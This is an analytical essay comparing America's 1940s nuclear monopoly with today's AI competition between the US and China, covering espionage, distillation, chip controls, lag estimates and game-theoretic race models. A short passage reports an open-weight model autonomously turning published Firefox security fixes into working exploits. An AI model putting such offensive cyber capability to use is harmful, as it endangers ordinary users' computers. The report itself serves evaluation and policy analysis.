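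The later estimates were worse partly because the people making them thought little of Soviet industry. Leslie Groves, the general who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1948 that comparing the two countries was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". He also believed that the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium and would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use what it had. The United States was secretly trying to buy up the world's best deposits. But the Soviet Union mined a great deal of uranium in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, in the region where the American monopoly had given Washington little leverage.

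Some of the most valuable information became public in August 1945. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, so Stalin wasn't gambling on that when he gave the Soviet project almost unlimited resources. Six days later the American government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical history of the Manhattan Project that showed the scale of the effort and hinted at which methods had succeeded. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves, who was obsessed with secrecy, had approved the report because he thought it would be of little use to the Soviet Union. When he noticed that the first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the plutonium reactors at Hanford, he had the passage removed from the second, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and found the deletion.

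Spies supplied much more. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device copied it closely. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The design saved time only because the Soviet Union was a large state willing to pay for the mines, reactors and chemical plants it still had to build. In 1946, when they already had the design, Soviet engineers were struggling with their first experimental reactor. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite thinks that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one.

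American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the test on special paper filters. Even so, some senior officials refused to believe that the monopoly was over until they saw more evidence, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Others had been so sure of the American lead that they had opposed building a detection system.

The United States kept a lead in nuclear weapons for years afterwards. It was first to develop the hydrogen bomb and many improvements in the size and accuracy of weapons. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched each of these advances and that the United States could never exploit its superiority while it lasted. This sweeping claim leaves out what the superiority may have deterred, but it fits the years of monopoly well.

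### The offer to give the bomb away

While it was the only nuclear power, the United States made the most ambitious official proposal yet for sharing a powerful technology. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, published the proposal in March 1946. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who did most of the work.

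The Acheson-Lilienthal Report judged that inspection alone would fail, because if states ran their own enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with the product. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all uranium and run every dangerous activity. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose, so other countries would have warning in time to react. States could still do research and run power reactors, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to prevent its use in bombs, though scientists later realised that denaturing does not work.

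The Authority would spread its plants across several countries. If the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have all of them, so joining would be less risky. The United States would hand over its facilities and bombs in stages, but the report did not say when the country would stop making new bombs.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch insisted on changing the plan rather than just delivering it. On 14 June 1946, he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005), then presented his revised version.

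The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had relied on openness and early warning. One of Baruch's changes was to demand swift and certain penalties for violators, possibly including atomic attack, that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The veto became the most famous dispute of the negotiations, although it probably mattered least. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the only serious penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and a veto could not stop other countries from going to war.

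The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States revealed anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that this asked the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, after which Washington would decide whether to go on with the game. American planners would also have learned from the survey where Soviet mines and plants were. The lack of that information was one of the main obstacles to a preventive strike, so the survey looked to Moscow much like a way to choose targets.

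Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal five days later, and it reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have had to disarm first and trust the Soviet Union afterwards. Historians think the Soviet government proposed the plan mainly for propaganda. In July, while the talks went on, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. When the UN commission voted on Baruch's plan in December, ten members supported it, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

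### Whether a better offer would have worked

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the RAND researchers Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance. They infer that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that freezes one country's advantage. If they are right, the plan failed because of its terms, and fairer ones might at least have had a chance.

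Zaidi and Dafoe are more pessimistic. They think the plan would have failed even if some of the obstacles had been removed. Any scheme had to proceed in stages, and every possible order left one side exposed for a while. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have threatened Stalin's closed state. Many of the plan's American supporters backed it only as long as it required no real sacrifice from the United States, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating largely for show. After August 1945, Stalin committed fully to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

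Zaidi and Dafoe have the stronger argument, at least for 1946. Baruch's terms were lopsided, but Gromyko's recollection suggests that Stalin wanted his own bomb more than he wanted fair terms. However, there is much less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, and nobody tested whether Stalin would accept the original report's proposals. Approaching the Soviet Union earlier might have worked better. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, but Roosevelt seems to have left their meeting mainly wondering whether Bohr was a security risk.

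### What happened to Britain

America's treatment of Britain is a better guide to its willingness to share, because it had far less reason to distrust the British. Britain had started a bomb programme before the United States did and had sent scientists to join the Manhattan Project. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill privately agreed that their countries would continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat.

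Roosevelt died the following April, and few people in Washington knew about the agreement. On 1 August 1946, while Baruch's plan was before the United Nations, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. The act put atomic energy under a civilian commission and made it a crime to pass restricted information to any foreign country. It contained no exception for Britain, which built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. Congress restored close cooperation on weapons only in 1958, after Britain had exploded a hydrogen bomb.

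Roosevelt's promise is probably the nearest precedent for Putin's 2017 promise to share AI. Roosevelt also promised to share a technology before his country had it, and he made the promise to an ally that had contributed to the work. Once the United States had the technology, the decision whether to share it fell to another president and a Congress that had never heard of the promise and considered the technology too valuable to give away.

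### Would an AI monopoly be more usable?

An atomic bomb was useful mainly for destroying a city or threatening to, and most disputes between states were too small to make such a threat credible. A country that alone had far superior AI could use it every day. It could break into a rival's networks, speed up its own weapons research, or prepare its diplomats for a negotiation, none of which would require killing 100,000 people. It would also have less trouble with supply. The United States needed four years to get from 2 bombs to 170, whereas the owner of a model can run as many copies as its chips allow as soon as training ends.

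AI might also provide the knowledge of where to strike that planners lacked in the 1940s. The Modern War Institute considers whether very advanced AI could track missile submarines by tiny disturbances in the water. It expects AI to help the side hiding the submarines as well, for example through swarms of underwater drones that imitate a submarine. A decisive lead in this contest might therefore be brief and hard to recognise.

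Zaidi and Dafoe also note that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, so the Soviet Union did not need to match every American warhead to be safe. They see no obvious plateau like this for AI. If there is none, a follower could not make itself safe by reaching a certain level of AI capability, and a lead could still matter after the monopoly ended.

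An AI monopolist, however, would face rivals far better armed than Stalin was. In 1948 the Soviet Union could overrun Western Europe but could not seriously damage American cities. An AI monopolist would be deterred from the start unless it could disarm Russia and China, whereas the United States was deterred only after 1949. This is probably the most important difference, and it favours the rivals.

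An AI monopolist would also find it harder to prove what it had, and threats work badly on a rival that does not believe them. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, but a government that demonstrates a new way into its rival's networks shows the rival what to repair. The Modern War Institute doubts that either side would know when the other had reached superintelligence, since it would leave no equivalent of the radioactive debris that paper filters collect after a nuclear test.

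Theft would hurt an AI monopolist more than it hurt the United States. After Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, it still spent four years building the industry to make the bomb, whereas a spy who copied a model's weights would deliver the finished product. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, after studying the leaks from the Manhattan Project, expects rival AI teams to stay close behind even a project as secretive as Los Alamos.

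Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb existed, when neither side had a monopoly to protect or to fear. Baruch made the American offer after Hiroshima, when Stalin had already decided to build a bomb and Congress was about to forbid sharing. Putin's offer to share AI could face the same problem. A country that waits until it leads in AI before offering to share will make the offer when its rivals have the most reason to suspect it and its own politicians have the most to lose.

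## Can one country or company monopolise AI?

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 covered one finished product, the atomic bomb. AI has several layers: the ideas behind the models, the people who understand them, the weights, the compute, and the use of AI across an economy. A country could hold one layer while its rivals had most of the rest. Rivals can acquire some layers faster than others. They can learn an idea in an afternoon, but a factory for advanced chips takes years to build and needs machines that only one company makes. Nobody has a monopoly on AI as a whole. The closest thing to a monopoly is the control the United States and its allies have over the best chips.

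### Ideas and the people who carry them

A rival can pick up an idea by reading a paper or hiring someone who worked on it. Sometimes it only has to learn that the idea works, as Stalin did from Hiroshima. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing its training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, the following January. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that by February R1 was 5 points behind the best American models on Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. The idea was valuable, since reasoning models have advanced by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and models without it by only 6, but OpenAI had it to itself for about four months at most.

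Companies can slow the spread of ideas by publishing less, but employees who leave still take what they know with them. Lack of compute probably holds followers back more than secrecy does, since a rival who hears of a good idea still has to run experiments to make it work in a large model.

Segal writes that the United States attracts the world's most talented AI researchers, while China trains close to half of those in the top tier. The American position therefore probably depends on people who could stay in China or go back. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent. It also reports that China accounts for 69.7 per cent of the world's AI patent filings and 23.2 per cent of publications. Patents and publications are a poor guide to who has the best methods,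 because the leading companies keep many of theirs secret.

### Copying a model

The quickest way to get a closed model is to steal its weights, which takes as long as copying a file. The thief still needs chips to run the model.

In 2026 American officials complained publicly about a slower method, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower opens accounts with the leading company, sends its model a huge number of questions, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower doesn't have the leader's weights, so it needs a decent model of its own and the compute to train it. The leading company can limit how many questions each customer asks, hide the model's reasoning, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

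A White House memo in April described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind. Two House committees said Chinese firms had generated millions of exchanges through fraudulent accounts, according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency made a similar accusation in September. China rejects these charges.

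The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps. According to Heffernan's summary of the study, American companies have about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese ones, which would put them about 13 months ahead without distillation. The institute puts the actual lead at about 6.5 months and thinks distillation closes roughly half the gap. The estimate assumes that a 16-fold increase in training compute is equivalent to 13 months of progress, and a modest error in that conversion would change the result a lot. It may also credit distillation with gains that came from published research, or from Chinese engineers learning to do more with fewer chips.

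Several of the leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so whatever they learn from the most advanced American AI also reaches everyone else. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Researchers at Epoch AI gave it security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It broke six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each, though the researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. In April, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability.

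### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates count the months from a leading model's release until a follower matches its score. Epoch AI does this with its index. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and keeps some private so that developers can't train on them. CAISI (2026) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a stronger Chinese model in July.

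Others have measured only hacking skill. The British government's AI Security Institute used 70 set tasks and simulated attacks on company networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index.

| Follower and leader | Source and date | Lag in months |
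|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | CAISI, May 2026 | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 and the American frontier | CAISI, July 2026 | about 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
| Open-weight and closed models | Epoch AI, average from January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | AI Security Institute in The Decoder, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
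| Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The rows are not independent, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

A follower looks closer to the leader on tests whose questions are public. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, but on CAISI's own suite it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. Before GLM-5.2 appeared, a Norwegian defence researcher, Havard Tveit Ihle, found that Chinese models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Developers may be training on the published questions without meaning to. CAISI also believes that the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency probably has a political agenda and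 points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant.

The length of the lag also depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average and 8 points lower on its index. At 14 points of progress a year, 8 points is nearly seven months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains one source of such differences in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Scores rise in jumps as companies release models, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. An analyst can measure the lag from the leader's model above, from the one below, or from a smooth line through all the leader's models. The smooth line seems best because it depends least on exactly when companies release their models.

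Measuring the lag in months also doesn't show how much better the leading model is. According to Stanford's index, the top American model had 1,503 points on Arena in March and the top Chinese one had 1,464. That 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The index also gives the gap as 2.7 per cent, but this percentage means very little because the zero on a scale like Arena's is arbitrary.

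CAISI's comparison makes the gap look far larger. It treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale it reports, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. Arena and CAISI tested different models in different months, but their results differ mostly because they measure different things. Two models can give equally pleasing answers to everyday questions even if only one can finish a hard engineering task.

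In September 2026, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him saying that a leader does not open its technology to others. Even a year is longer than any of the recent estimates above, but it is within the range Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. Trump may have been counting models that American companies have not released, which outsiders cannot check. His figure is close to the 13-month lead that the Institute for Progress would expect from compute alone.

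The Chinese lag changes quickly. The Korea Times reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July to ninth by mid-September. On 9 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, 5 points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and defences against distillation take effect. Even if a government knew the exact lag, it could not infer from it how many copies of a model its rival can run, or whether the rival's army knows how to use them.

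### Who has the compute

A rival can buy, smuggle or make chips, or rent time on chips in another country. Each of these is much slower or more expensive than downloading a file. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. These shares count chips by location, so a chip in Thailand counts as Thailand's even when a Chinese company rents it.

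ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that the chips China had bought, smuggled, made and rented by April 2026 amounted to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that compares a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. A colleague working separately estimated what China's models would need for training and everyday use and got nearly the same number, but both analysts thought the estimates could be trusted only to the right order of magnitude. By October the Institute for Progress put the total at 4.6 million, including 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. About 65 per cent of the 2027 total would come from chips designed in the United States. Chinese developers can gain or lose access to rented foreign chips within days. In November the Commerce Department announced a rule meant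 to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports.

Epoch AI estimated that month that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI had no official figures for Horinger, so it worked from satellite images, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains. It counted and measured the cooling equipment, worked out how much heat it could remove, and inferred how much electricity the chips could use. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, and checked the power figure against the substation and the backup generators.

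Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment, and that it will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If 81,000 is 7 per cent of Colossus 2, the American site has nearly 1.2 million. China's estimated total in October was about four times that, of which Horinger holds less than 2 per cent. China therefore has enough chips for a site the size of Colossus 2, but they are spread among competing companies and many buildings. The difference between the two sites reflects how far China has concentrated its chips more than how many it has, and a government that decided to put them together could narrow the gap faster than a new factory could.

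### Who makes the chips

The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines that print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it does not ship them to China. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep a processor busy. Most of it comes from South Korea.

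China has to make chips without the most advanced printing machines. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a September estimate that 26 per cent of the 7-nanometre chips made by SMIC, China's main foundry, are usable, against 90 per cent at TSMC. A Shanghai company announced a less advanced printing machine in 2023, but no factory has used it yet. Epoch AI says the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

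Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since it has plenty of energy. Heffernan also expects energy to decide the contest, and notes that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. But more electricity helps only if there are chips to run on it. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China makes worse AI chips and fewer of them, and that much of Huawei's production still relies on a stockpile of TSMC parts from before the controls tightened.

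Memory is Huawei's main constraint at present. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei will produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Huawei plans to get round its manufacturing limits by stacking circuits vertically, but the first AI chip made that way is not due until 2030.

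The American lead in chips therefore looks likely to last until about 2030. Groves was wrong about how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb, so forecasts like this deserve some suspicion, though the two cases differ. The Soviet Union needed only enough plutonium for a few bombs, whereas China has to match an industry that keeps growing. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has already started small-scale production of a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, so China could close the memory part of the gap sooner than the rest.

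Washington could also give up much of its advantage by allowing chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The United States also doesn't control this layer alone, because it needs the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to cooperate. A war over Taiwan could cut off chip supplies to American companies as well as Chinese ones.

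### American companies on Chinese models

The United States does not have a monopoly on useful AI, since many American companies use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated this for seven months, collecting documents from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In findings published on 20 November, they concluded that American businesses, from start-ups to the largest corporations, increasingly choose Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best.

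Anysphere, for example, built its own coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that in August 60 per cent of American requests, measured in tokens, on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. People who use such a service are probably looking for low prices, so the figure is weak evidence about large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also excludes companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. Airbnb says it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs its few Chinese ones through American providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

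The committees report that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. This exaggerates the saving, because it compares models of different quality. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, the Chinese model ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the test. But GPT-5.4 mini is closed, so its customers depend on OpenAI.

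The chairmen regard this as the start of a different monopoly. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and which Congress then paid $5 billion to remove. They say that Chinese developers are selling at a loss with state support, that new licences require some large customers to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company that has downloaded Kimi can keep using it whatever Moonshot or Beijing decides, and can switch to another model with at most some months of work. But the company has no right to the next version, and a two-year-old model may not be worth much. Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of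 geopolitical risk.

All this is good evidence against an American monopoly on AI useful for ordinary business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich, whereas hardly anyone did paid work with R1 in early 2025. The evidence against an American monopoly on the most advanced AI is weaker. If the committees are right that much of China's progress comes from distillation, the Chinese models depend on American ones and would improve more slowly without them.

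### Could a company be the monopolist?

Private companies now pay for most AI work, whereas the American government owned the bombs and the factories in the 1940s. Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion Washington invested in non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. Heffernan quotes a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American technology companies will spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against about $102 billion for China's largest. Very few companies can afford to compete at this level, and most governments cannot.

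At least three companies remain close together. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first on Epoch AI's index, with Google 3 points behind, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That gap equals less than three months of progress. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then scored 5 points above the previous joint record.

These scores mostly cover models that companies have released, and a company may have something better in-house. CAISI's July tests are a rare case that included such a model, the restricted Mythos Preview. On a private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent, while Opus 4.8, then one of the best models Anthropic sold to the public, scored 61. Anyone who judged Anthropic by what it sold would have badly underestimated it. But keeping the model private did not give Anthropic a monopoly. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI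 released in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, scored 78 on the same test. It also beat Mythos Preview on one of two hacking tests and lost clearly on the other.

A company that wanted a monopoly would also have trouble paying for it. Staying at the frontier costs so much that the company must either sell access to its model or find investors willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on a product without customers. If it sells access, any buyer can try to distil the model. Cheap open-weight models make a monopoly harder to fund by pushing down the price of all but the very best models. A company could escape the problem by using its private model to make money directly, for instance by designing drugs or trading shares, or by speeding up its own research until nobody could catch up. The last of these is the feedback argument applied to a company instead of a country.

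Governments would probably intervene before a company got that far. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the company responded by switching it off for everyone. Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that the episode increased demand for GLM-5.2. Foreign customers lost the model overnight though they had done nothing wrong, which is the situation Putin described with his remark about a button.

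Segal worries instead that companies could have too much power over governments. The companies understand their models better than regulators do, and they could cut a weak state off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or content. A company that has to obey Washington may still be able to dictate terms to a small country. China's government has spent a decade building close links between technology companies and the armed forces, so a Chinese company would probably have even less room to act alone than an American one.

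### What can be held, and for how long

A country can keep a new idea to itself for a few months, and it can keep skilled people only as long as they want to stay. Rivals can match a released model's capabilities in roughly four to ten months, possibly more if companies get better at stopping distillation. A company can protect an unreleased model for as long as its security holds, but a competitor may build something similar within weeks. Nobody can monopolise the use of AI across an economy, although many countries will be slow to develop that use, and those that rent their models can lose access overnight.

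Advanced chips are the exception, because the United States and its allies can probably keep most of them until about 2030 if they keep working together and choose not to sell them. So far, an estimated 16-fold advantage in training compute has produced a lead of only six or seven months. The advantage would matter much more if AI took over AI research during those years, because a rival that copied every idea would still lack the chips to run the AI researchers.

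## Does calling AI a race to rule the world make the race more dangerous?

A government may relax or hurry in response to a lead of six or seven months, depending on what it thinks the winner will get. Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. A government that believed him might take risks it would otherwise refuse in order to come first, such as deploying an AI system before anyone knew how to control it.

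### How Putin's sentence travelled

Elon Musk took Putin's sentence as a warning and replied that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, presented the two men as agreeing. Its title, *Putin and Musk are right: Whoever masters AI will run the world*, doesn't mention war.

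Putin probably did little to shape American policy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), American fears of losing an AI race also began in 2017, but in response to a Chinese government plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* reports that in 2024 the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people.

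Donald Trump's second administration adopted the comparison. According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. His department posted that AI was the next Manhattan Project and that "THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. That summer the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", which begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. By the autumn of 2026 Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Putin revised his own version of the claim at about the same time.

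American officials have disagreed about what winning the AI race means, and their definitions have supported opposite policies on chip exports. Some of Joe Biden's advisers feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, so they restricted chip exports to China. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said that winning meant the world running on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad.

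### A race in which speed costs safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why such a race might end badly. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

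A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Because *e* is the difference in value between a team's own success and a rival's, it also measures how much the team values coming first. Someone who believes that the winner will rule the world, and who dreads the likely ruler, has an *e* close to 1.

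Two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows any team's capability, including its own, settle at a safety level of *s* = 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. Half of all wins end in disaster, so a win is worth 0.5 on average, and the extra chance is worth 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 less safe, a loss of 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change. If both were more careful than this, either could gain by cutting its safety. With *n* teams, they settle at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that is more than 1.

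The two teams end up with a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Because both gave up the same amount of safety, each still wins half the time, as it would have if both had taken every precaution.

Knowledge changes the result. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weak teams cut more corners than strong ones. If everyone knows everything, the stronger team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the other gains nothing by undercutting it. That level is the gap in capability divided by *e*. With a gap of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses *s* = 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

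| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every column, and so does doubling μ, which makes skill count for more and cutting corners for less. Ignorance is always safest in this model, which suggests that publishing estimates of how many months China is behind could add to the danger. But the teams in the model never hold false beliefs. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a competitor who overestimates a rival may put too much into capability, making the race riskier than it would be with full information. Accurate estimates could therefore reduce the risk if competitors would otherwise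 overestimate their rivals.

These percentages come from invented numbers and are not forecasts. The model proves that if precautions slow teams down, a single winner takes the prize, and a disaster would harm everyone, then teams that care more about winning will be less safe. It cannot show how much real precautions slow teams down. Some probably slow them very little, since customers also want AI systems that behave well.

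### Followers who gamble

Teams in Armstrong's model choose once, whereas real competitors can wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on an immature version because it has little other chance of winning, so the danger falls when it catches up. Hatz summarises the paper as a warning about closely matched competitors, which covers only the first case. A China several months behind and frightened of American dominance could be more reckless than one that had caught up.

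The same model implies that safety research can increase the overall risk. In one example with fairly low enmity, the leader and the follower both hold back as long as their most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time they deploy it. If research brings that figure below about 17 per cent, both deploy at once, and the overall risk goes up. When enmity is high, however, states may already be deploying their most dangerous versions, and making those safer reduces the risk, so Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that safety research is harmful in general.

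In both models a disaster is at least as bad as losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let it be far worse in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure the researchers base loosely on surveys of AI experts. States have more reason to race when the winner's advantage is larger, and more reason to pause when losing control would do more harm. In intermediate cases, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will keep racing.

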